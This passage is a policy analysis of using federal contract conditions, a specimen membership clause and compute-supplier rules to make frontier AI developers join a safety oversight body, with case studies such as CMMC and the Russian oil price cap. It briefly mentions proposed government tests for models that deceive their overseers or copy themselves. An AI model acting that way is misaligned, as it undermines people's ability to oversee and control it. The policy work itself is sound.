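The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to seek "full and open competition". They may restrict who can bid only as far as their needs require or another law allows. Requiring membership in one private body is hard to justify under that test. A developer outside the body might have better safeguards than any member, and the agency would be rejecting it for something that does not affect the product. Members would also have a say in who could bid against them for contracts.

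The Government Accountability Office, which decides many bid protests, has objected to solicitations that required one private laboratory's seal and did not allow other proof that a product met the same standard. A developer excluded for not being a member could make a similar argument. Without a statute, an agency would therefore probably have to accept equivalent proof of safety.

A developer that could satisfy the agency directly would no longer need to join. The rule would then require developers to meet the standards, and membership would only be a convenient way to show that they do. Such a developer would still bear most of the cost of complying with the body's rules, but would avoid its fees and its power to suspend members. This is a small loss if the purpose is to make developers safer, but a larger one if the purpose is to give the body enough members and authority to govern the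 industry.

An agency could instead recognize any body that met published criteria. These would have to include a minimum number of members and a board with an independent majority, so that a developer could not qualify by setting up a lenient body of its own.

### A government review as the condition

The best-known recent proposal on federal contracts avoids the problem of a private body because it does not call for developers to join any organization. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to President Trump on 11 May, a month after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had raised fears about cyberattacks. The group's president, Brad Carson, recommended making federal contracts conditional on a developer having completed a government evaluation before deployment and received "a greenlight for release".

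The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would develop the tests. Carson wanted them to cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and suggested considering other risks, such as models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves. The review would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Both figures would include affiliates, so a company could not avoid the review by splitting itself up.

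Carson also proposed mandatory reports to the government under the Defense Production Act and, later, an enforcement office that could issue fines. To protect the reviews from politics, he suggested that reviewers step aside if their part of the government was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. He urged Trump to work with Congress to put the scheme into law, because the next administration could easily reverse an order.

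Godoy reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that CAISI already reviewed some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Carson's proposal would have given these companies a financial reason to keep cooperating. It also fits procurement law better than a membership rule would, because a public office decides and any developer can ask for the review. But a safety body could inspect its members all year and suspend one that hid an accident, while a government reviewer might not learn of the accident until the developer's next model came in for review.

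### What happened to GSA's AI clause

On 6 March 2026, GSA proposed terms for AI contracts, including one that could have caused trouble for members of a safety body. GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to disclose every AI system they used in their work for the government within 30 days of winning a contract. They also had to disclose whether anyone had modified or configured the system to comply with "any non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". A private body's safety rules could easily count as a commercial compliance framework.

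Suppose an oversight body requires its members' models to refuse detailed questions about making viruses more dangerous, and Calder Labs adds a filter to comply. Calder's contractor would have had to disclose the filter and give 30 days' notice before any material change to it. Those requirements would have added only paperwork, but the same draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the provider's "discretionary policies". Because Calder had chosen to join the body, an official could have argued that the body's rule was discretionary. Calder would then have had to remove the filter for the government or lose the government's business. The draft did not require developers to retrain models, so a refusal trained into the model would have been safer from removal than one from a separate filter.

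Companies objected to the draft for other reasons too. It banned foreign AI components, gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose, and made contractors responsible for every company that supplied their AI, even those they had no contract with. Companies also objected to the procedure, because GSA had put the clause into a routine update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts for commercial products, and at first allowed two weeks for comments. Kelsey Hayes, a procurement lawyer, said in FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* that she had never seen anything so substantive go through such an update. Companies with a schedule contract normally have 60 days to accept a new clause, and GSA can decline to renew the contracts of those that don't, according to the National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock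 Is About to Start* (2026).

GSA published a new version of the clause in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that this version dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals. Contractors now had to disclose changes made to comply with "non-US federal government statutes, regulations, or policies". A private body's rules no longer seemed to trigger this duty, though a state's AI law might. But GSA tightened the clause's political terms by requiring contractors to "ensure" that a model followed the administration's "unbiased AI principles", where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts.

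Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections in August, including that the clause might exclude open-source AI. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must now disclose only changes made at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. They probably would not have to disclose changes made to follow an American safety body's rules.

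Terms of service may still cause a conflict. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and commercial terms. If a safety body required its members to forbid some use in their terms of service, the clause would override that ban wherever the two conflicted. A government that wants its suppliers to belong to a safety body should therefore exempt the body's rules from the clause.

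GSA's experience also shows how much a president's order can change before it becomes a contract term. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that followed the unbiased AI principles, but the clause took almost 15 months to come into force, and by then it required contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, told FedScoop that the changes reflected how "unworkable" the original requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A membership condition would be much easier to check, so its opponents would be more likely to attack the choice of body or ask for exemptions.

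### A specimen clause

The sample membership clause below assumes that an executive order requires agencies to adopt it and that a suitable AI safety body exists.

> (a) *Coverage.* This clause covers any developer whose model the Contractor supplies under this contract and which, together with its affiliates, spent at least $100 million in the past 12 months on compute to train frontier models.
>
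> (b) *Standing.* At award and at each later order, the developer must appear in good standing on the public register of [named body], or hold a finding under paragraph (c).
>
> (c) *Equivalent proof.* A developer may instead show CAISI that it meets the body's published safety requirements and accepts equivalent inspections. CAISI must decide within 60 days and give written reasons. A finding lasts one year.
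>
> (d) *Flow-down.* The Contractor must include this clause in every subcontract, at any tier, for the supply of a covered developer's model. For a model that anyone may download, the Contractor must check the register itself.
>
> (e) *Waiver.* The head of the agency may waive paragraph (b) for up to 180 days if no other model meets an urgent need, and must report the reasons to Congress.
>
> (f) *Loss of standing.* The Contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of learning that a developer has lost its standing. The Government will place no new orders for that developer's models. Existing use may continue for 90 days, with security repairs. The Government may then end the affected work unless the developer has regained its standing or obtained a finding under paragraph (c).

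Paragraph (a) uses Carson's spending threshold of $100 million. At the $2 per chip-hour and the utilization assumed earlier, that pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the clause would cover developers somewhat before they reached 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Biden's order required reports. The condition concerns the company that trained the model, even if the contractor is a consulting firm or a reseller.

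The equivalent proof in paragraph (c) is there mainly to satisfy the competition rules. It also gives a developer an alternative to membership if competitors on the body's board treat it unfairly. A developer that the body had suspended for good reason could try to use it too, so CAISI should read the body's decision before making its own. CAISI would also need enough staff to judge a developer's practices, or developers couldn't use the alternative in practice.

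A flow-down clause is a term that a contractor must also impose on its own suppliers. Paragraph (d) needs one because the developer is often not the contractor. GSA had trouble with this part of its own clause. Its March draft made the contractor responsible for everyone who provided the AI, and its June version divided suppliers into four roles with separate duties. Pullin and her colleagues point out that some of these suppliers had no government contract and might not even know they were supporting one. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

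GSA's final clause applies to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI. It does not require contractors to pass on the terms about foreign origin and control for fully open models or open-source components, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor may still depend on a model's developer for information the contractor must report. Membership is simpler because a contractor can look it up without the developer's help, so the specimen can cover downloaded models without their developers having to sign. But the specimen would stop contractors from using an open model by a large non-member, and those that had built products on such a model would have to replace it.

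The waiver in paragraph (e) is for cases where the only model that can do an urgent job comes from a non-member. Without a time limit on waivers, the best developer could rely on them indefinitely instead of joining.

Paragraph (f) follows the staged approach of the Calder example, in which new work stops first and ordinary customers have 90 days to leave. GSA's June version also eased termination by requiring written notice and a chance to correct the problem before the government ended a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under a membership clause, the contractor usually can't correct the problem, because the suspended company is its supplier. The contractor should be able to use the 90 days to switch to another developer's model, and the government should not treat the suspension as the contractor's own failure.

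### The Pentagon's certification program

The main precedent for such a condition is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon created because it could not rely on defence contractors to report accurately on their own security. Contractors had already promised to protect sensitive unclassified information, and CMMC added checks they had to pass before they could win a contract. At the program's second level, which is the most disputed, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements, and for many contracts a private assessor must confirm that it does. A non-profit, the Cyber AB, accredits the assessors.

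This condition requires contractors to meet a standard, and private firms assess whether they do. Contractors do not have to join the Cyber AB, and they can choose among competing assessors, so no single private firm controls access to defence work.

The Pentagon planned four phases a year apart. The first began on 10 November 2025 and relied largely on self-assessments. The second, from 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessments compulsory for many contracts. In May, Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were only around 100 assessors, while experts thought the program needed thousands. The Pentagon had estimated that roughly 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. At one assessment a week each, 100 assessors would need almost 15 years to assess every company once, but a certificate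 lasts only three years.

Cost was the other complaint. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* cites Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups of firms are similar, about two thirds of the higher figure comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, and cheaper assessors would save only part of the rest.

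On 13 July, less than four months before outside assessments were due to become compulsory, the Pentagon suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review. On 3 September it told its contracting officers to remove the outside-assessment requirement from existing contracts and active solicitations. Self-assessments and the underlying security duties remained, and executives told Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, that contractors should not take the pause as the end of the program. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said "Compliance doesn't equal security," and more than half of respondents to the review wanted a pause and some reform.

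An AI membership clause would avoid much of this trouble. Assessing a dozen developers wouldn't take thousands of assessors, and a company that spends $100 million on training can easily afford $593,800. Small firms that supply the developers' models would only have to check a register. People who can assess a frontier model might still be scarce, and the body would compete with its own members to hire them.

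Protecting the clause from a change of policy would be harder. The Pentagon withdrew the assessments through a class deviation, the same instrument GSA used to introduce its AI clause. Companies that had paid early for an assessment were left with a certificate the government no longer required. A developer deciding whether to join a safety body might reasonably wait to see whether the rule survived, especially if a new administration was due before the first deadline.

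Demand for certification continued after the government paused its requirement. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey by the assessment firm Redspin, in which 78.2% of organizations were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23.3% of the main contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, and another 39.5% had not decided. Redspin sells assessments, so it has an interest in these results. Many subcontractors had also heard nothing from their main contractors, which may mean that the requirement continued through inertia. Still, a condition that large contractors have written into their own supply agreements can remain after the government loses interest in it.

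### Buying DNA from screened suppliers

The federal government used a condition on research funding to influence suppliers of synthetic DNA through their customers. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. Screening can reveal, for example, that someone has ordered part of a dangerous virus. The suppliers had to declare publicly that they followed the framework.

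Many leading suppliers already belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a private body with its own screening rules. The government could have required membership, but chose a published standard that any supplier could meet. In May 2025, days after the condition was due to apply, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, a deadline they missed. Like CMMC, the framework shows that the government can attach safety conditions to its money, but provides little evidence about their long-term effect.

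### How much a developer would lose

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A year later, Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at that rate.

Federal demand has grown since. On 27 October 2026, GSA and Anthropic agreed a 40% discount on government use of Claude models. Anthropic estimates that the discounts will save the government $1 billion and that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). If the saving is 40% of the list price, the list price would total $2.5 billion and the government would pay $1.5 billion. That is 2.3% of $65 billion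 if the government spends it in one year, or about 1% a year if it spends it over 27 months, the length of OpenAI's similar agreement. These figures rest on Anthropic's estimate, which nobody has independently verified, and include state and local customers that a federal clause would not cover.

A developer would compare the profit on these sales with the cost of joining. At an assumed profit margin of 50%, sales of $1.5 billion a year would earn it $750 million. If the body made members wait 30 days before each major release, and each wait cost a tenth of a month's revenue, a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion and two major releases a year would lose about $1.1 billion a year, more than it would earn from the contracts. A developer that already tests its models for a month before release would lose much less and might join.

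In the earlier notation, *p* may also be lower than it looks. No other customer is an exact substitute for the federal government, but when chips are scarce, a developer can sell other customers the computing power that agencies would have bought. Losing federal contracts would have a negligible effect on Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. Anthropic lost government work because of a dispute with the Pentagon, but its revenue kept growing in 2026 while the dispute continued.

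Developers seem to value government customers for more than the immediate income. Under its previous agreement with GSA, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google offered its Gemini models for $0.47 per agency. The companies may have hoped that officials would get used to their products and pay full price later, or that private customers would trust a supplier the government had chosen. A membership condition would put those benefits at risk too, but their value is hard to estimate.

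Flow-down could add to the leverage in two ways. The simpler is by covering agencies' indirect purchases. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) and The Vanguard USA report that the October agreement lets agencies buy Claude directly or through resellers, with purchases through cloud providers to follow at the same discount. If a clause applied only to developers that sold directly to the government, a non-member could sell the same model through a reseller and lose almost nothing. Flow-down prevents this, but it mostly protects leverage the clause was supposed to have.

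A broader version would cover the contractors' own business, as Section 889 does for Huawei equipment. Suppose that Calder earns $10 billion a year from five groups of sales:

| Calder's sales | Revenue | Narrow flow-down | Broad flow-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to federal agencies | $200 million | Lost | Lost |
| To agencies through clouds and resellers | $200 million | Lost | Lost |
| To contractors, for use in products they deliver to agencies | $100 million | Lost | Lost |
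| To the same contractors, for their other business | $2 billion | Kept | Lost |
| To everyone else | $7.5 billion | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Total loss | | $500 million (5%) | At least $2.5 billion (25%) |

Calder could lose even more under the broad version, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google are federal contractors too. If the rule barred them from selling a non-member's model to anyone, Calder would lose the private customers it reached through their clouds. If it also barred them from renting chips to non-members, the purchasing rule would make access to their compute depend on membership.

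An agency could hardly go that far without Congress. Congress enacted Section 889, and a ban on all business with non-members would have much less to do with economical purchasing than a condition on the models an agency buys. GSA also narrowed its clause when companies objected. The March draft covered AI that a contractor used in performing a contract, but the final clause excludes internal back-office systems that the government can't access. A membership clause with the same exclusion would let a defence contractor use a non-member's model for payroll, sales and most of its own software.

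## Leakage: developers who use suppliers outside the rule

Leakage is frontier development that continues with suppliers the rule does not bind. Even if a law bound every supplier in the United States, a developer could still rent chips in Japan or Malaysia. The amount of leakage to expect depends mainly on whether developers find it commercially worthwhile to join the safety body. A developer joins if the fees and delays of membership would cost it less than the more expensive compute, lost contracts and lost time it would face outside.

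### When leaving is cheaper

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $65 billion a year, owns no chips, and trains and releases one model in the year. If it joins, it pays a $10 million fee and has to delay the release. In the example about government contracts, a 30-day wait cost a tenth of a month's revenue. This developer already does most of the required tests, so the delay costs it only 1% of a month's revenue, or $54 million. If it does not join, it pays extra for the $140 million of compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run and gives up $20 million of profit on government contracts.

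| Cost in $ million | Outside compute costs 30% more | Outside compute costs 50% more |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | 10 | 10 |
| Release delay | 54 | 54 |
| **Total cost of joining** | **64** | **64** |
| Dearer compute | 42 | 70 |
| Lost profit on contracts | 20 | 20 |
| **Total cost of staying outside** | **62** | **90** |
| Cheaper choice | Leave, by $2 million | Join, by $26 million |

The developer joins once the premium on outside compute exceeds

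(10 + 54 − 20) / 140 ≈ 31%.

The table leaves out the cost of lost time. If a 30-day delay costs $54 million, each day costs $1.8 million, so membership becomes cheaper than moving to a new provider once the move delays the model by two days.

An outside provider can make the same calculation. If it has enough spare chips, it will charge slightly less than 31% extra, because it would lose the customer at a higher price. The premium would reach 50% only if the provider had high costs or other customers were bidding for the same chips.

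A developer of this size would probably train something much larger. If frontier runs have kept growing at their earlier rate, a frontier run in December 2026 takes 3.6 to 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and costs $5.0 to $6.9 billion at the same price per operation. A premium of less than 1% would then be enough to make the developer join. Even if the delay cost a tenth of a month's revenue, a premium of 8 to 11% would be enough. Newer chips would lower the cost of the run, which would raise these percentages somewhat, but a small rise in the price of compute still matters most to the firms with the largest runs.

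This assumes that the outside provider has enough chips. If it had only 10,000 H100s free, the 10²⁶ FLOP run, which takes 91 days on 32,000 chips, would take 292 days. The extra 201 days would cost the developer about $360 million, so it would join the safety body even if the provider charged no premium. With even fewer chips, the model would be obsolete before it was finished. Offering more money would not help much, because other customers have contracts for the remaining chips and a new data centre takes time to build. A rule therefore doesn't have to bind every supplier, as long as the suppliers outside it can't together provide a competitive cluster.

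A frontier run on the December trend would need a cluster of 1.2 to 1.6 million H100s for 90 days, at the speed and utilization assumed earlier. Most estimates of the compute outside American control date from around the end of 2025, so they understate what exists now, but they show which sources come close to that size.

### Clouds abroad

According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. If a rule bound only the five largest owners of AI chips, who held 71% of the total, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents would remain outside it. A frontier training run would need between a fifth and just over a quarter of those. If the number outside the rule has since grown as fast as the world total, a run would now need only 6 to 8% of them, though most already have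 users.

Single contracts can be large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each B200 is as fast as 2.5 H100s, that cluster could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 11 weeks, but a frontier run would take roughly eight to ten years. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A data-centre executive based in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers, according to TechSpot.

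Those arrangements were widely considered legal until BIS's November rule, which requires a licence for chips that serve Chinese companies on this scale. The rule does not stop an American non-member from renting the same chips, and it might make them cheaper. The Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese customers to use much of Southeast Asia's new capacity, which they had reserved for five to seven years. If those customers lose it, the owners will need other tenants and may accept a low premium.

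Power is a tighter constraint on frontier training abroad. In 2023 Heim and Egan considered 10 megawatts enough for a large training run, and cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres had more capacity than that. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 10 megawatts supports about 7,000 chips, which would take almost 14 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier run in December 2026 would need 1.6 to 2.2 gigawatts using H100s, or somewhat less with newer chips.

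A non-member could therefore use foreign clouds today to train a model a generation or more behind the leaders. Training a frontier model looks possible only if a very large provider stays outside the rule, or if a foreign government wants the business enough to help build the data centres.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips

Export controls have already created an illegal market in AI chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips would be 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, but the share could have been from 1% to 40%.

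A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations, not all of them proven, cover nearly 300,000. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and prosecutors had noticed about a quarter of the trade, but considered anything from 10 to 80% plausible. It also estimated the total from the number of sellers in China and the amount each sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, and the final figure combines them.

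The trade in restricted chips has probably continued. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

If one developer had all 660,000 H100-equivalents, it could finish a frontier run in five to seven months. But the chips are split among many buyers, and one seller described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. Smuggling in such small orders can supply developers behind the frontier, but it is a poor way to build a frontier cluster. An American developer would also find it hard to hide a large data centre full of chips it was not supposed to have.

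The resale prices help estimate the premium that a strict chip condition might cause. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their list price. If chips account for 60% of the cost of compute, a buyer would pay 30 to 60% more for compute at those prices. The developer in the example would leave if the premium were 30% and join if it were 60%.

No American condition can cover Chinese-made chips, but China makes few of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China, mostly less powerful versions. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

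ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from all sources, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of it is domestic chips and compute rented abroad. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies appear to use, also came to about 2.8 million. All of that compute could finish a frontier training run in five to seven weeks. A Chinese developer might therefore manage one if the state or a few large companies concentrated their chips on it, leaving less for their other customers, but American non-members would be unlikely to get a share of that compute.

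An access condition also gives Chinese developers little reason to join. The United States already refuses to sell them its best chips, so it has less left to withhold. An American body would have to offer them something for joining, such as access to better chips, but Congress is moving to tighten their access.

### Small sites and open models

A developer without one large cluster could try to combine many small ones. At 500 chips per site, a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 65 sites, and a frontier run would need 2,300 to 3,200. The sites would also have to exchange updates to the model. For a 500-billion-parameter model, each full exchange is a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. Ordinary training exchanges updates after every step, so the sites would have to exchange them far less often, which would probably make training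 less efficient.

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP. A frontier run in December 2026 is at least 60,000 times as large, and would still be at least 600 times as large if this kind of training had improved a hundredfold since 2024. Training over many small sites can produce useful models, but for now it looks useful mainly to developers behind the frontier. This doesn't apply to training over a few large sites with fast connections. Where those sites are domestic, whoever pools the cloud providers' records would have to deal with the problem.

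A non-member needs less compute to get around the rule if it starts from an open-weight model, because it can then spend all its compute on reinforcement learning. A cluster the size of Tencent's would give it more than 10²⁶ FLOP for this in three months. TechCentral points out that no authority can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, so no supplier can withdraw the starting model. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to models, and he released his company's latest model openly.

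A non-member that builds on open models depends on what others choose to publish. If the best open model is a year behind the frontier, the non-member starts a year behind and must close the gap with better training. Open models therefore mainly help developers who are behind the frontier, though these developers can come close to it if a leading developer publishes its best work. The oversight body could restrict what its members publish, but that would not affect Chinese developers outside it.

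### The price cap on Russian oil

Western governments have already tried to control a trade through suppliers that served only part of the market. In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and their allies capped the price of Russian crude oil at $60 a barrel. They could not tell buyers in India or China what to pay, so they barred their own shipping and insurance companies from handling Russian oil sold above the cap. More than 80% of Russia's seaborne oil exports had depended on Western services, according to *The Dynamics of Evasion* (Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes, 2025).

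Russia responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers that did not use those services. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Finnish think tank, and S&P Global both track how much Russian crude still travels on tankers linked to the G7 and its allies. CREA's figures come from Katinas and Raghunandan (2025); Raghunandan and Katinas (2025), *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*; and Wickenden and Levi (2026), *August 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*. S&P Global's 2026 figures come from Lin (2026) and a later article by Lin, *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap*.

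| Month | Share of Russian crude on G7-linked tankers, CREA | The same, S&P Global |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 38% | 27.5% |
| November 2025 | 27% | 24.4% |
| January 2026 | | 23% |
| March 2026 | | 20.3% |
| August 2026 | 34% | |

The two organizations count differently, so figures can't be compared directly across the columns. Both sets of figures show that most Russian crude now travels on ships without G7 links. By CREA's count, tankers under Western sanctions carried 61% of Russian crude in August 2026. G7-linked tankers still carried 72% of refined oil products, so crude has shifted away from them more than refined products have.

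The share also changes with the price of oil. When Russian crude rose above the cap in March, Western tankers withdrew. Lin reported that their share reached its highest level in a year in July, after prices had fallen. But the cap does not explain every change. The November drop came as American sanctions on Russia's two largest oil producers took full effect.

In the fourth year of the war, Russia exported 6% more crude than before the invasion but earned less from oil because it had to sell at a discount, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). The cap and the other sanctions thus made the trade less profitable but did not shrink it. Since then, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has raised prices and brought Russia an estimated €31 billion in extra revenue over six months.

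Cardoso and colleagues simulated how the strictness of such a rule affects evasion. In their model, the shadow fleet's capacity grows from 2.0 million barrels a day to 5.2 million in two years. They compared the $60 cap with a complete ban on Western services. In the first quarter, Russia's profit is $5.5 billion under the ban and $8.9 billion under the cap. But the ban also gives Russia a stronger reason to acquire tankers, and by the second quarter Russia earns more under the ban than under the cap. Over 20 years, each policy reduces the present value of Russia's profits by more than 23%. Which policy does more harm depends on the assumptions, and the ban does slightly more if demand for oil responds more strongly to its price.

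An access condition might similarly increase investment in foreign clouds. If membership were very expensive, more developers would sign long contracts abroad, and providers would build data centres to serve them. But tankers are much easier to replace than AI chips. Nearly half of the shadow tankers that carried Russian oil in August 2026 were at least 20 years old, and an old tanker can carry as much oil as a new one. A frontier cluster needs recent chips, and TSMC makes most of those. The world's AI compute also grows about 3.3-fold a year, so it would be about 11 times as large by the time a provider had spent two years catching up.

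Liquefied natural gas from Russia's Arctic coast may be a better comparison. Exporting it all year requires ice-breaking carriers. There are only 15, and Western companies own 14 of them (Wickenden and Levi, 2026, *July 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*). Russia's own shipyard has delivered two more and is building four. Owners of scarce equipment have more influence and keep it longer, but the other side still works on replacing the equipment.

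The membership rule would be easier to check than the price cap. Shipowners and insurers can't see what a buyer paid for the oil, so they rely on documents from traders, who can falsify them. A cloud provider could look up a developer directly in the register. The governments behind the cap also wanted Russian oil to keep reaching the market, because a shortage would have raised prices for everyone. Unlike an AI safety body, they therefore had a reason to tolerate some evasion.

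Leakage is worse for AI in another respect. Every barrel of oil needs space on a ship, so the size of the fleet outside the rule limits how much oil can avoid it. A developer that completes one successful training run outside the rule can then copy the model to any number of data centres.

### Bringing in allies and subsidiaries

Heim and colleagues think their scheme for compute providers can succeed only if several countries adopt it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Heim and Egan suggested first approaching the countries with the most data centres, including Britain, the EU members, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. Their 2023 list doesn't name Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand, where large American cloud firms have since invested more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

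The United States could offer chips in return for cooperation. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country in the middle group could have raised its limit of about 50,000 H100s to up to double that number by adopting matching chip controls, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains. But the country could not have moved up to the group of close allies, however much it cooperated. A membership rule could offer a similar exchange, preferably with a route to full access. Heim and Egan also mention threatening to withhold chips, but think a scheme works best when countries share its purpose.

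That threat could deter a single provider. In the first example, a foreign cloud could charge a non-member at most $44 million extra, and a company that needs $1 billion of Nvidia chips a year would not risk its supply for that. A frontier contract worth $5 billion would be more tempting, especially if the provider already had the chips it needed.

As more countries join, the rest gain more from staying out, because their cloud providers face less competition and can charge non-member developers closer to the most they will pay. Countries in an alliance may also bargain for exemptions. In July 2026 Greece blocked a package of EU sanctions until it won permission for European companies to keep carrying Russian gas to buyers outside the EU. Wickenden and Levi found that one Greek shipping company, Dynagas, would receive almost all the benefit. In 2022 Hungary and Slovakia won an exemption for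 oil delivered by pipeline that still has no end date. An ally with a fast-growing data-centre industry could demand a similar exemption from the AI membership rule.

Allies would also have reason to object to enforcing the decisions of a private American body. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's framework gives no African government a voice in the body, and that the board would come from industry, the US government and the open-source community. It might be better if each country recognized its own oversight body and all participating suppliers accepted developers in good standing with any of them. The countries would have to agree on minimum standards first, or developers would choose the most lenient body.

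Duties on foreign subsidiaries would need less diplomacy. Congress could require American cloud firms to apply the rule in every data centre they control, at home or abroad. American sanctions on Iran have covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies since 2012, so there is a precedent. In a private scheme, a provider could put the same condition in its contracts worldwide.

Companies can get around this approach by changing who owns a data centre. Heim and Egan warned that unilateral American rules might lead providers to transfer their overseas sites to foreign entities. The law could count long-term leases and management contracts as control, but a genuine sale would still put the site outside the rule. The host country might also forbid a local company to follow American instructions, as the EU has done with some American sanctions. Duties on subsidiaries would probably work well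 for a few years and then less well as new foreign owners entered the market.

### How much time partial coverage buys

Supporters of a partial rule can argue that delay is useful even if determined developers eventually find other suppliers. Cardoso and colleagues give a historical example of an apparently essential supply that proved replaceable. In the Second World War the Allies destroyed most of Germany's ball-bearing factories, but German arms production continued because manufacturers found substitutes. Russia similarly got around the oil cap by building a fleet, but it lost money in the meantime.

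For AI, the delay could be substantial at first. A non-member with a cluster like Tencent's could train a model in 11 weeks using as much compute as frontier models used about two and a half years earlier, if the growth trend is right. The model would probably be less far behind in ability, because the developer could use newer training methods or start from an open model. The gap would also shrink if foreign providers built larger clusters. GIS Reports' *Shadow fleet keeps Russia’s oil exports beyond Western reach* suggests that Russia's parallel trade networks may outlast the sanctions. Clouds built for non-members could likewise stay in business after the first non-members joined.

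Delay is most useful if governments and the oversight body use the time, for example, to improve their tests or to pass a law that covers developers directly. The body can also use the time to make membership cheaper. If it could do the required tests in 20 days instead of 30, waiting for them would cost the developer in the first example $36 million, and the developer would join at any premium above 19%. Faster testing might therefore prevent more leakage than another year of negotiations with a reluctant ally. But if the body saved the ten days by dropping difficult tests, it would keep its members but learn less about their models.

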